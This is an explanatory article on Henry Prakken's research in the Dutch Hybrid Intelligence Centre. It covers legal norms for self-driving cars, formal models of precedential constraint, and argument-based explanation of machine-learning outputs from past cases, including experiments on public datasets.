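# Henry Prakken's work in the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre

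## The programme and Prakken's part in it

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a ten-year Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. It began in 2019 and brings together researchers in computer science, psychology, ethics and law. Henry Prakken is professor of AI and law at Utrecht University, where he studies how computers can model legal argument. In 2020 he co-wrote the Centre's research agenda and advertised a PhD project on explaining a machine's decisions to the people who use them or are affected by them. Wijnand van Woerkom took the position, supervised by Prakken, Davide Grossi and Bart Verheij. Prakken has since done most of his work for the programme with van Woerkom, Grossi and Verheij.

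### The Hybrid Intelligence Centre

The programme's money comes from Gravitation, which University of Groningen's *Gravitation grant for designing hybrid intelligence* describes as a Dutch government scheme that supports consortia of leading researchers. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* gives the amount as 19 million euros, and Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* gives it as 20 million over ten years. The founding members were VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. According to University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, the programme runs until 2029 under Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam, and Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021. That probably explains why more recent descriptions, such as TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), list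 seven universities instead of six. Most of the budget seems to go to young researchers, since van Harmelen's slides, *Hybrid Intelligence*, list 30 PhD students and postdocs in the first cohort, 20 in the second and 25 in the third.

The Centre defines hybrid intelligence as the combination of human and machine intelligence, meant to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. Its founders divided the work into four themes, which VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* describes roughly as follows:

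- Collaborative: how to build agents that work well with people and take account of each side's strengths and limits.
- Adaptive: how such systems can cope when the team or its surroundings change.
- Responsible: how to make ethical and legal concerns part of a system's design and operation.
- Explainable: how people and machines can explain to each other what is happening and what they want to achieve.

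The Centre has since regrouped its projects, though there is little public evidence of this. Cultural AI's *Hybrid Intelligence* refers to the four themes as the "original organisation". The team behind a newer Utrecht and Groningen project, Utrecht University's *Correct Reasoning in Hybrid Intelligence*, places it under a challenge called Trust and Trustworthiness and a use case called Hybrid Law. Prakken's project dates from the earlier arrangement, and its subject matter falls under the responsible and explainable themes.

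### What the research agenda asks

*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) sets out the state of the art and open questions for each theme. Prakken is one of its 26 authors, as are Grossi and Verheij. The article does not identify who wrote which part, so it is evidence of what he endorsed but not of what he personally proposed.

The responsible theme is motivated by the complaint that people often do not know what information a decision about them is based on and have no way to dispute it. The agenda's goal is to develop systems that can reason about legal constraints and moral values, act within them, and understand the consequences of their own decisions. This includes reasoning *about* machines, for instance whether manufacturers should bear strict liability, or how designers can turn an abstract value such as privacy into a concrete requirement.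 It also includes reasoning *by* machines, for which a designer might build in a known moral theory or let users state their own norms while the system runs.

Legal reasoning was the more mature area. Programs that apply a formal version of the legislation to facts as a human user interprets them had already worked in practice for social benefits and tax. Their weakness is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the work of obtaining legal knowledge and encoding it in a form that a computer can process. In 2020, Akata and colleagues regarded this as a major barrier in many domains. They thought that deep learning on large collections of legal text might help, but expected it to be very hard to extract the necessary knowledge that way. The newer Correct Reasoning project is investigating whether generative AI can produce the formal representations.

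Two of the agenda's questions on responsibility are relevant to the later work on precedent. The first is how to verify an agent's architecture and behaviour. The second is how to measure a system's ethical, legal and societal performance so that designed and learning systems can be compared. Van Woerkom and his supervisors later developed a way to count how often a system's decisions conflict with one another, which partly answers the second question.

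Akata and colleagues drew on research into how people explain things to each other. Everyday explanations are contrastive, in that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They are also selective, since people pick one or two causes from a long chain, and social, since the explainer adapts the account to what the listener seems to believe. Akata and colleagues recalled that early researchers on expert systems, the rule-based advice programs of the 1970s and after, wanted explanations to contain justifications and not just a trace of the program's steps. For machine learning, they noted a shift towards explaining the training process, the underlying algorithm, or the relation between an outcome and the training material. Prakken's project concerns the last of these. The open questions about explanation included which types make a decision understandable, how to fit them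 to a user's needs and capabilities, and how to evaluate their quality and strength.

### Norms for self-driving cars

Prakken had worked on machines and legal norms before the programme existed. In a workshop paper, Prakken (2016) asked how to design autonomous systems whose behaviour complies with the law. He pointed out that the question arises even if a human remains liable, because that human has to ensure that the machine does nothing unlawful. In 2017, two years before the Gravitation award, he published a longer study that examined the problem for self-driving cars under Dutch traffic law.

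The study compares three approaches. Under regimentation, engineers design the car so that it cannot show unwanted behaviour and verify this before it drives, but they cannot foresee every situation it will encounter. Under the reasoning approach, the car holds a formal version of the traffic rules and reasons with them on the road. To do this, it must first recognise from its sensor data what the rules are about, for example by telling a pedestrian from a police officer giving directions. Under the training approach, the car learns lawful behaviour from many examples and engineers test the result empirically, but training does not guarantee that the car will behave lawfully.

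Prakken's main claim is that all three approaches need a formal specification of traffic law, even when the car never reasons with it, because the rules interact. Dutch drivers must keep right as much as possible, but in a motorway traffic jam they need not keep to the rightmost lane. An instruction from an authorised official takes priority over both rules. If an engineer wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam, no single article is enough to permit this, because it is lawful only if the traffic-jam exception applies and no official has ordered otherwise. Prakken therefore proposed writing the rules down with their priorities, as the legislator did, and then compiling them automatically into rules that list their own exceptions. Engineers could link each piece of the car's behaviour to a compiled rule, which would let them check the design and maintain it when the law changes.

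Logic can represent this layered structure well, but vague terms much less well. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic, and it can override the more specific rules below it. Prakken discussed a Google car that Californian police stopped for holding up a queue. Google had capped its speed at 25 miles per hour in a 35-mile-per-hour zone for safety. He argued that this cautious driving would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands. A rule-based program cannot determine on its own what counts as impeding traffic, or when a rule needs an unwritten exception.

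Lawyers often settle such questions by looking at past cases, and the field of AI and law has well-developed models of how they do it. Prakken doubted that these models would help a car on the road. The most influential ones model disputes between two parties, and a car has no opponent to persuade. Dutch case law on traffic liability was also too sparse and inconclusive to guide a car's driving. He put more hope in standards that government and industry would draw up together, possibly with insurers.

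The study itself shows why Prakken went on to design a project around case-based argument. He held that opaque machine learning is less of a problem in a car, because the car has to behave lawfully but does not normally have to justify its actions. If something goes wrong, a log file may be enough for the court. He also held that statistical learning from case law requires a known and stable set of relevant factors, many decided cases, and little inconsistency among them. A system that advises on bail or benefits differs from a car in both respects, because someone may demand reasons for its output and its developers usually have a large file of past decisions.

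### The PhD project

Utrecht University advertised the position with a deadline of 31 August 2020, one of 15 PhD and postdoc places the programme was filling at its six universities. The university's fuller project description, *Explaining data-driven decisions with legal, ethical or social impact to end users*, names Prakken as the contact. It concerns systems that inform a human decision maker. Its examples include companies selecting staff, American criminal courts using predictions of reoffending in bail decisions, and government agencies looking for fraud.

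According to the description, such systems can make decisions more consistent and better informed, but many are black boxes, whose inner workings their users cannot inspect or understand. Some models, such as those built with deep learning, are too complex to understand, and companies keep others secret. In either case, outsiders cannot examine whether a particular output was legally or morally sound. This matters in law because citizens have a fundamental right to a justification of any legally relevant decision, and many procedures and regulations embody that right.

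Prakken planned to treat the model as a black box. The project would assume access only to the training data and to the model's outputs for chosen inputs. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, the thesis that came out of the project, Van Woerkom (2025) uses the usual term for this approach, post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a finished system's output with little or no access to its inner workings. The advantage is that one method can work for very different models. Other researchers prefer to build models that people can understand from the start, which avoids the problem of explaining a black box but does not help someone facing a closed system that is already in use.

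The explanations use the model's training data instead of its inner workings. In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples that each pair a situation with an outcome. A court's past decisions have the same form, so one can treat the examples as precedents. Together, the precedents make up the case base, and the new case to be decided or explained is the focus case. If the focus case is a refusal of bail, for instance, an explanation can cite an earlier applicant in a similar position whom the court also refused. The other side can then reply that the earlier applicant had a worse record. Utrecht University says the reason for using argumentation is that it allows such replies, so that users can critically examine the quality of an output as well as understand it.

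The project description sets out three questions, in increasing order of complexity:

1. How can a system generate argument-based explanations from the training data alone?
2. How can available domain knowledge enrich them, whether it comes from the engineers who design the explanation system or from users as they interact with it?
3. How can one model explanation as a two-way interaction between the system and its user?

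The second question raises the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again, but in a milder form, because the method should produce something before anyone has encoded any domain knowledge. The researcher was to cycle repeatedly through four phases: developing algorithms, designing criteria for evaluating them, exploring their properties through simulation and, where possible, formal proof, and testing the quality of the explanations in experiments with users. The user experiments are important because a proof that an explanation is well formed does not show that a lawyer or a citizen will understand it.

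"AI can support judges in their decisions but not replace them", Prakken said in Utrecht University's announcement *Henry Prakken appointed as Professor of AI & Law*. The final decision stays with the judge, who has to reach it on sound legal grounds and after hearing the parties. He added that an algorithm that predicts an outcome without giving any insight into the legal reasoning behind it is of no use to a judge. Accuracy alone does not meet this requirement, and a precedent-based explanation meets it only partly. In the announcement, the algorithm explains that its prediction is based on similar past cases with the same outcome. A method that never looks inside the model can show that the output fits those earlier decisions, which gives a judge something to check. It cannot establish that the prediction was based on them, because the model may have reached it in some other way.

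### Supervision and funding

Van Woerkom was a doctoral researcher at Utrecht from 2021 and defended the thesis on 15 October 2025. Prakken supervised the work with Grossi and Verheij, both from Groningen. Van Woerkom names the Hybrid Intelligence Centre as a full or partial funder and gives the grant number. Seven of the eight publications listed in the thesis are joint papers by all four. The first appeared in 2022 at a new international conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence.

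The thesis departed somewhat from the 2020 plan. Its research questions concern a general theory of when past cases constrain a new one, and how to use that theory to justify a machine's decisions and measure their consistency. They do not cover two-way interaction with a user, which was the third and most ambitious item in the project description.

Several of Prakken's other PhD students work on questions closely related to van Woerkom's, but there is no good evidence that the Centre funded their research. Their known ties are to the National Police Lab AI, where Utrecht researchers work with the Dutch police. Utrecht University's *Henry Prakken's PhD students* lists 16 graduates and two current students, but not who funded their research. Marcel Robeer, who graduated in 2025 with a thesis on explainable AI in law enforcement, describes that research in his Utrecht University profile as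 part of the lab's work. Daphne Odekerken, who also graduated in 2025, developed a precedent-based method at the lab that helps people classify fraudulent web shops. Joeri Peters, a current student, has written with Prakken and Floris Bex on justifying black-box predictions, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. mr. H. (Henry) Prakken*.

Prakken does not appear to have led a separate project on norm reasoning within the Centre, though Utrecht and Groningen run related ones. In Utrecht University's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence*, researchers plan to test whether a learning system recovers the reasoning structure hidden in artificial data, since earlier work found that a system can perform well even when its rationale is unsound. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2022) reports programme-funded research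 on this theme. The Correct Reasoning project continues that research and adds tests of how well large language models reason about law. Neither project description names Prakken, and he is not an author of the 2022 paper.

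## When an earlier decision binds a later one

An earlier decision supports a new one most strongly when the new case is at least as good for the same side in every respect. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. If a judge granted bail to someone with no history of appearing for trial, the judge should also grant it to someone who has always appeared and whose case is otherwise the same. The explanations that came out of Prakken's project rely on the result model, a formal theory of such reasoning that John Horty, a philosopher now at the University of Maryland, set out in 2004 and 2011. Van Woerkom and his supervisors extended Horty's model, partly using ideas that Verheij had developed with Bram Roth in the early 2000s.

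### Factors and the result model

A factor is a feature that is either present or absent and always favours the same one of two outcomes. Factors became standard in AI and law through the 1980s program HYPO, which built arguments about trade secrets from past cases, and through its successors. In a bail decision, strong ties to the community could be a factor for granting bail and a risk of reoffending a factor against it.

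The result model describes every case by its factors. Take a precedent Y and a focus case X. Let Pro be the factors that favour the outcome of Y, and Con the factors that oppose it. Y binds X to the same outcome if two conditions hold:

- Pro(Y) ⊆ Pro(X), so X has every supporting factor that Y had.
- Con(X) ⊆ Con(Y), so X has no opposing factor that Y lacked.

This is the a fortiori constraint. It does not require knowing how much each factor weighs, because the decision in Y already shows that its supporting factors together outweighed the opposing ones, and more support or less opposition cannot reverse that. If X lacks any of Y's supporting factors or has a new opposing factor, a court can distinguish it from Y, meaning that it can point to the difference and decide either way.

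Van Woerkom emphasises that the model is intended as a norm for decision makers, not as a classifier. It leaves the method of weighing the factors for and against an outcome to the court or program, and defines which results would be consistent with the earlier decisions.

Horty also proposed a reason model, in which a precedent includes the reason for the decision, a set of supporting factors that was enough to outweigh the opposing ones. Suppose a court judges a married man over 21 with a diploma to be at low risk of reoffending, and gives his age and diploma as the reason. Under the result model, this decision binds later cases only if the person is also married, whereas under the reason model it binds cases about unmarried people too. Each model can be expressed in terms of the other. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model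 as a reason model in which the reason always includes every supporting factor. Van Woerkom shows that one can get the reason model by deleting the supporting factors that the court did not rely on and then applying the result model. The project probably used the result model because training examples usually come with an outcome but no stated reason.

### From factors to dimensions

Many relevant facts come in degrees. HYPO already had dimensions, which are features with ordered values, such as the number of times a company had disclosed its secret. According to *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), 10 of its 13 dimensions were nevertheless simple yes-or-no features. Horty extended the result model to dimensions in 2019. In this version, a precedent Y with outcome s binds X if

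Y(d) ⪯ₛ X(d) for every dimension d,

where v ⪯ₛ w means that the value w favours s at least as much as v does. A factor is just a dimension with two values.

One of van Woerkom's examples concerns a person aged 20 with two prior offences and no high-school diploma, who was judged to be at high risk of reoffending. The example assumes that more prior offences point towards high risk, while greater age and a diploma point away from it. The precedent therefore binds the decision about anyone who is 20 or younger, has at least two prior offences and has no diploma. The table applies this to two new people.

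| Person | Age | Prior offences | Diploma | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precedent | 20 | 2 | No | High risk |
| New case | 19 | 4 | No | Bound to high risk |
| New case with a diploma | 19 | 4 | Yes | Open |

The 19-year-old without a diploma is younger than the person in the precedent, has more prior offences and is equal on education. No dimension supports a milder judgment, so the precedent binds. With a diploma, the same person is better placed on education, and the precedent no longer binds. This would be true even with 40 prior offences, because the model does not weigh dimensions against each other. Prakken's explanation method adds a way to argue that one difference compensates for another. "Open" means that this precedent leaves the decision maker free to choose, not that the person is low risk.

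If the decision maker called the 19-year-old without a diploma low risk anyway, the two decisions would conflict and the case base would be inconsistent. If the decision maker followed the precedent, the new decision would add no further constraint, since the older case already covers everyone the new one would. Van Woerkom calls a precedent a landmark if no other precedent makes it redundant in this way.

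Van Woerkom proves that when age and prior offences are the only dimensions, no finite case base settles every possible case. For example, no precedent binds the decision about someone who is older than everyone previously judged high risk and has more prior offences than anyone previously judged low risk. This is another reason not to treat the model as a classifier.

### Missing facts

Horty's model assumes that the decision maker knows whether each factor applies. If "married" is missing from a description, the person may be unmarried, or nobody may have asked. Prakken examined this difference between absent and negated factors in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (2021). Van Woerkom's models allow any feature to be unknown and treat unknown dimensions much as Prakken did.

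A precedent can bind a new case only if the new case matches whatever supported the precedent's outcome. Suppose a court judged someone under 21 to be at high risk without knowing whether that person was married. The precedent can bind the decision about a married person under 21, because the court didn't rely on marital status. It cannot bind the decision about someone whose age is unknown, because youth supported the original judgment and the new person may be older. In effect, the model fills in every unknown fact, in both the precedent and the new case, with the value least favourable to the precedent's outcome.

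Gaps in precedents can also hide a conflict between them. Suppose one court grants bail knowing only that the applicant has a job and a criminal record, and another refuses bail knowing only that the applicant has family ties and a history of missing trial. Neither decision breaks a constraint set by the other, but together they would require a court to both grant and refuse bail to an applicant with all four features. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen". He shows that it cannot arise when every precedent is complete, because two complete precedents that bind a new case in opposite directions must already conflict with each other.

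### Reasoning in steps

Courts rarely go straight from the facts to the outcome. CATO, a program that followed HYPO and was designed for teaching law students, represented the steps in between as a factor hierarchy. In CATO, if a company disclosed information in negotiations, that counts against the claim that it protected its secrets in dealing with the defendant. That claim supports a more general one, that the company made efforts to maintain secrecy, which in turn supports the conclusion that the information is a trade secret.

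*Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result model to such hierarchies. The method applies the a fortiori constraint at each intermediate concept as well as at the final decision. If a precedent relied on a finding that the new case does not yet contain, other precedents may supply it. The method repeats this step down to the basic facts.

Bail shows what this adds. In van Woerkom's illustration, the risk of reoffending counts against bail and itself depends on other factors. A criminal record and being male raise it, while a diploma, marriage and being over 21 lower it. Consider an unmarried woman over 21 with a criminal record and a diploma. She has always appeared for trial but poses a flight risk, and nobody has yet assessed her risk of reoffending. There are two precedents:

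- A court granted bail to a married man with a diploma and no record, having found him at low risk of reoffending. He had always appeared for trial and posed a flight risk.
- A court found an unmarried woman under 21, with a record and a diploma, to be at low risk of reoffending.

The younger woman's case binds the court to find the older woman at low risk, since they differ only in age and being older favours low risk here. Given that finding, the man's case binds the court to grant her bail, because she matches him on the risk of reoffending and on past appearances, and her flight risk is no worse than his.

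A flat list of basic factors cannot yield this conclusion. Unlike the man, the older woman has a criminal record and is not married, so a court can distinguish her case from his. The younger woman's case does not help, because it contains a risk assessment but no decision to grant bail. In the hierarchical model, that case would help the older woman get bail even if the court had refused the younger woman bail on other grounds, because only the finding about reoffending matters.

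Later in 2023, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues combined hierarchies with ordered values in *Hierarchical a Fortiori Reasoning with Dimensions*. Precedents in this model set a range instead of an exact outcome. Suppose a court gave a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence a risk score of 5 out of 10, and a 20-year-old man with four prior offences a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two prior offences must then receive a score between 5 and 8.

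That range of scores constrains her bail even before anyone picks an exact one. Suppose she is not a flight risk and has appeared at half of her past trials. An earlier defendant with a score of 2, no flight risk and an 80 per cent appearance rate had bail set at $2,500. Another, with a score of 9, a flight risk and a 30 per cent appearance rate, had bail set at $20,000. Her bail must therefore lie between these amounts. This bail range is wide, but a few more precedents could narrow it.

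### What new information can change

The latest statement of the theory is an article published online in March 2026. In it, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint*, present four models, one for each combination of simple or ordered features and single-step or multi-step reasoning. Some of the models are conservative extensions of others. This means that if one gives the richer model only the simpler kind of information, it produces exactly the same binding conclusions as the simpler model. Van Woerkom's thesis proves which models contain which:

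| Model | Features | Reasoning | Simpler models it contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result model | Present or absent | One step | None |
| Dimensional result model | Ordered values | One step | Result model |
| Hierarchical result model | Present or absent | Several steps | Result model |
| Dimensional hierarchical result model | Ordered values | Several steps | All of the above |

All four models are monotonic, which means that neither a new precedent nor a new fact about the focus case ever undoes a binding conclusion. The hierarchical model was not monotonic as first published. The 2023 definition required only that the new case have no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. An applicant whose risk of reoffending was unknown passed that test, but failed it as soon as a new precedent established that the risk was high. The thesis makes the model monotonic by requiring a positive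 finding that the opposing factor does not apply, if its absence supported the precedent. This rules out some constraints that the old definition allowed. It also allows some that the old one ruled out, because an opposing factor in the new case no longer matters if the precedent left that factor undecided.

Monotonicity means that adding a decision never cancels an earlier constraint. A new precedent can still bind the focus case to the opposite outcome, in which case both conclusions stand and the case base is in conflict. The only way to represent a court overruling a precedent is therefore to remove that precedent from the case base. New facts about an old case, however, can cancel a constraint. If the person in a precedent turns out to have had an extra feature that supported the outcome, the precedent no longer binds new cases without that feature.

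### The assumptions behind the theory

The models assume that each feature favours the same side regardless of the other features. Prakken and Giovanni Sartor gave a counterexample in 1998: rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, while the two together may be a reason to go. If a runner stayed at home on a hot, dry day, the result model also binds the runner to stay at home on a hot, wet day. Van Woerkom accepts that the model may impose the wrong constraint in such situations.

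A hierarchy removes part of the problem because it can represent a feature's different effects separately. In the bail illustration, being over 21 lowers the risk of reoffending but is assumed to raise the risk of flight, so on a flat list it would count both for and against bail. A hierarchy does not help with the jogger example, where the features interact within a single step.

The models also assume that the list contains the features that matter, and every binding conclusion depends on that assumption. In the example of the 20-year-old, the number of prior offences counts but their seriousness does not. Suppose someone split the offences into misdemeanours and felonies, as van Woerkom does in another illustration. If the 20-year-old had two felonies and the 19-year-old had four misdemeanours, the precedent would no longer bind. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether to make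 that split, because the formal theory does not determine it.

Van Woerkom acknowledges that critics, including Horty himself, have doubted that the result model and its dimensional version fit the common law. One gap is that the models treat every precedent alike, whereas in practice it matters which court decided a case and when. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) adds time and jurisdiction to handle conflicting precedents. Van Woerkom replies to the critics that the models are still useful as a general account of a fortiori reasoning, particularly for AI. This seems right for the project's purposes, because someone checking whether a program treats similar people alike does not need the program to follow English or American doctrine. The check does have less legal authority as a result.

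### Bench-Capon's objections and the reply

Trevor Bench-Capon, a long-standing researcher in AI and law, is the main critic of the hierarchical models. He objects that intermediate concepts are not part of the law. He argues that knowledge engineers invented the hierarchies to describe how judges had reasoned, and that nothing suggests judges would recognise them. He also objects that an intermediate concept can apply more strongly in one case than in another, so treating it as simply present or absent gives wrong results.

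The debate uses a family example. Max has folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and his mother Jo lets him have ice cream. Emma has made her bed but interrupted her teacher, and she asks their father Jack for ice cream. In terms of intermediate concepts, both children behaved well at home and badly at school, so it seems Jack must follow Jo's decision. Bench-Capon thinks Jack may refuse, because interrupting a teacher may be worse than not paying attention. He would compare only the basic facts. Max's case would then not bind Jack, because Emma did not fold her clothes.

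Bench-Capon also criticised a hierarchical version of the reason model, and Canavotto and Horty, who developed that version, were the first to answer him. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, they did not dispute his account of the trade-secret programs, but replied that they were studying normative reasoning in general. They also argued that comparing basic facts discards the parent's decision that good behaviour at home matters more than bad behaviour at school. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) agree in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, but point out that this does not answer the objection about strength.

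Prakken and van Woerkom's own reply starts with the model that uses simple factors. In this model, Max's case binds Jack if the description of Emma's case includes a finding that she tidied her room, but not if it lists only the basic facts. The model therefore does not force anyone to decide in terms of intermediate concepts. But they concede that it cannot directly express that interrupting is worse than inattention. They get around this by changing the facts so that both children had also handed in their homework, though they call that analysis "a bit ad-hoc". They also state this model with the 2023 condition on opposing factors, so the later proof of monotonicity does not cover their version.

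The stronger part of the reply treats the intermediate concepts as dimensions. Prakken and van Woerkom give Max a 2 for behaviour at home and a 3 for behaviour at school. Emma gets a 3 at home, because they assume that making a bed does more for a room than folding clothes. Nobody has yet rated her behaviour at school. Max's case binds Jack only if it implies that Emma's behaviour at school was worth at least a 3. It does not, because Emma interrupted her teacher and Max did not, so Jack may refuse her the ice cream. If she had only been inattentive, as Max was, Jack would have to give it to her.

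This answers the objection about strength, but someone now has to judge how strongly each concept applied. When the model does bind Jack, the result depends partly on the assumption about bed-making. Bench-Capon knows that different strengths lead naturally to dimensions, but he prefers to convert the dimensions' values back into factors. Prakken and van Woerkom respond that this requires cut-off points, which are sometimes hard to identify in practice. They add that basic factors vary in strength too. In a trade-secret case, for instance, the strength of the factor that the defendant bribed an employee may depend on exactly what the defendant did. Bench-Capon's objection would then apply equally to the flat model he defends.

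Prakken and van Woerkom say they are not competent to judge whether Bench-Capon is right about the legal status of intermediate concepts in existing common-law systems. They defend the model as an account of rational decision-making in any legal system that treats such concepts as relevant. They also argue that anyone who uses intermediate concepts to explain decisions, as Bench-Capon recommends, should want those concepts to be applied consistently. That argument is stronger for explaining a machine's output than for describing the common law. So far it applies only to the result model, because nobody has built a version of the hierarchical reason model that uses dimensions.

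## Explaining a machine's output by arguing over past cases

If a precedent binds the focus case, citing it gives a simple explanation of the machine's output. Otherwise, an explanation has to address the differences between the cases. A fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA) does this through a dispute in which one side cites a precedent for the output and the other attacks the citation. Prakken (2020) introduced the method in a workshop paper, *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. Prakken and Ratsma (2022) extended it in an article with the same main title, adding experiments from Rosa Ratsma's master's thesis at Utrecht. Neither paper acknowledges the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, so AF-CBA is better seen as the PhD project's starting point than as its product.

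### The moves in a dispute

AF-CBA takes the machine's output as given. It needs the training data and some knowledge of which outcome each feature favours. The program then plays both a proponent, who defends the output, and an opponent. When features are dimensions, the dispute runs as follows:

1. The proponent cites a best precedent. This is a case with the same outcome as the focus case and as few relevant differences as possible, meaning features on which the focus case is weaker for that outcome.
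2. The opponent can point out those differences (a *Worse* move) or cite a counterexample, which is a precedent with the opposite outcome.
3. The proponent answers a Worse move by claiming that other features, on which the focus case is stronger, make up for the weaknesses (*Compensates*). The answer to a counterexample is *Transformed*. It changes the cited precedent to match the focus case wherever the focus case is weaker, which produces an imaginary precedent that binds.

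A player wins when the other has no move left. An explanation has to be a winning strategy, which is a tree containing an answer to every attack the opponent could make. The rules come from Phan Minh Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, which reduces a debate to a set of arguments and the attacks between them. A winning strategy shows that one should accept the cited precedent even by the theory's most cautious standard.

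In the precedent from the previous section, a decision maker judged a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no diploma to be at high risk. Suppose a program now gives the same rating to a 25-year-old with five prior offences and no diploma, and that the case base contains the case of a 25-year-old with one prior offence and no diploma who was rated low risk.

| Player | Move | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
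| Proponent | Cites a precedent | The 20-year-old was rated high risk. |
| Opponent | Worse | The new person is 25, and greater age points away from high risk. |
| Proponent | Compensates | Five prior offences instead of two make up for the difference in age. |
| Opponent | Cites a counterexample | The 25-year-old with one prior offence was rated low risk. |
| Proponent | Transformed | If the person in the first precedent had been 25 and still rated high risk, that precedent would bind the new case. |

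The proponent wins, and the user learns that the rating follows from past decisions *if* three more offences outweigh five more years of age. Neither precedent shows that they do, so a defendant's lawyer could reasonably dispute that assumption.

When a precedent has the opposite outcome, the relevant differences are the features that make the focus case weaker for the *precedent's* outcome. The low-risk precedent in the example has one such difference, since the focus case's five prior offences support a low-risk rating less than the precedent's one. Without that difference, the precedent would have bound the program to a low-risk rating.

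With simple factors, the proponent has more specific replies. In one of Prakken and Ratsma's examples, the precedent is a trade-secret case that a company won partly because the defendant had deceived it. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee instead. The opponent objects that the deception is missing, and the proponent replies that bribery can substitute for it, as both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. The opponent also objects that the new product can be reverse-engineered. The proponent answers that the precedent had a similar weakness, since the information was available elsewhere. The proponent can also argue that one difference cancels another, even though the two are not alike.

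Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if there is a suitable precedent to cite and every objection has a permitted reply. This holds even if the case base forces only the opposite outcome, because the proponent may reply with an empty compensation, which amounts to saying that the differences do not matter. They concede that such a justification is weak, but point out that the user can learn from it that accepting the output would make the case base inconsistent. A win is therefore no evidence that the output is correct, and the useful information is what the proponent had to assume to win.

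### The 2022 experiments

Prakken and Ratsma tested AF-CBA on three public datasets, none of which contains legal decisions. Mushroom describes hypothetical mushrooms as edible or poisonous, Churn records whether telecom customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Admission concerns applicants to master's programmes. Each case served once as the focus case, with all the others as possible precedents. Correlations in the data determined which outcome each feature favoured.

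| Full datasets | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Average number of best precedents per focus case | 82.4 | 76.7 | 105.9 |
| Focus cases bound by a precedent with the same outcome | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

The first problem is that if about 80 or 100 precedents are equally good, the choice of which one to show the user is somewhat arbitrary. The second is that the dispute seldom develops, because in more than nine out of ten focus cases the proponent could cite a precedent with no relevant differences and so had nothing to compensate for. The share was lower in random samples of 500 cases, at 77 per cent for Mushroom and 62 per cent for Churn. AF-CBA's distinctive moves therefore seem most useful when precedents are scarce, as they often are in law.

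When the proponent did have to compensate, it could usually cite some advantage of the focus case over the precedent. Across the three sets of 500, every best precedent needed an empty compensation in only one focus case. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the advantages cited were enough to matter.

Prakken and Ratsma also applied the method to the predictions of real classifiers, its intended use. On Admission, a precedent bound the predicted outcome for 95 per cent of correct predictions and 69 per cent of incorrect ones. On the full Churn data the figures were 97 and 94 per cent, so a user can tell almost nothing about whether a prediction is right from the fact that a precedent binds it. This seems to be mainly because many Churn cases conflict with one another, and the case base often binds a customer to both outcomes. Telling users about such conflicts could help, because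 the Churn classifier was less accurate on the cases involved. Its F1-score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.72 on inconsistent cases and 0.89 on consistent ones.

### Better precedents and stricter compensation

In the PhD project's first work on AF-CBA, the 2022 workshop paper *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues revised the choice of precedent and gave a more precise account of compensation. The paper acknowledges funding from the Centre.

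The original definition compared precedents by their sets of differences from the focus case, and these sets included the precedents' exact values. Suppose the focus case is a 40-year-old with two prior offences who was rated high risk. One high-risk precedent involved a 20-year-old with three prior offences, so the focus case is weaker on both age and offences. Another involved a 50-year-old with four, so the focus case is weaker only on offences. The original definition ranks both precedents as best, even though the second seems closer, because "four prior offences" is not among the first precedent's differences.

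Van Woerkom and colleagues instead count the features on which the focus case is weaker and choose the precedents with the lowest count. They break ties by choosing those that share the most values with the focus case. On the same three datasets, the average number of best precedents fell to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. This makes the choice much less arbitrary, though they call the definition "somewhat ad-hoc". The definition also gives every feature equal weight, so a trivial difference counts as much as a serious one.

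Compensation needed more work, because the 2022 experiments had allowed any advantage to make up for any weakness. One explanation from the Churn data shows the problem. The program predicted that a customer would stay, although he had been a member for three months less than the customer in the precedent and had spent $21 less in total. The features listed as possible compensation included his lower monthly charge, but also his being male.

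Van Woerkom and colleagues treat compensation as a relation that someone has to specify, and suggest three properties it might have:

- If some advantages compensate for a weakness, adding further advantages does not undo this.
- Advantages that compensate for several weaknesses also compensate for any one of them.
- Two separate compensations can be combined into one.

They then point out a flaw in the original set-up, which uses only the focus case's values. Suppose the focus case is aged 50 and the precedent was 45. A designer might decide that a five-year gap is too small to matter. But a rule that ignores the difference when the focus case is 50 would also ignore it if the precedent had been 20, because the rule cannot take the precedent's age into account.

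Their solution is to compare whole cases through a relation they call justification. For a precedent Y and a focus case X with the same outcome, let W be the values on which X is weaker than Y, and B its remaining values. A compensation rule then gives the following relation:

Y justifies X if and only if Y binds X, or B compensates for W.

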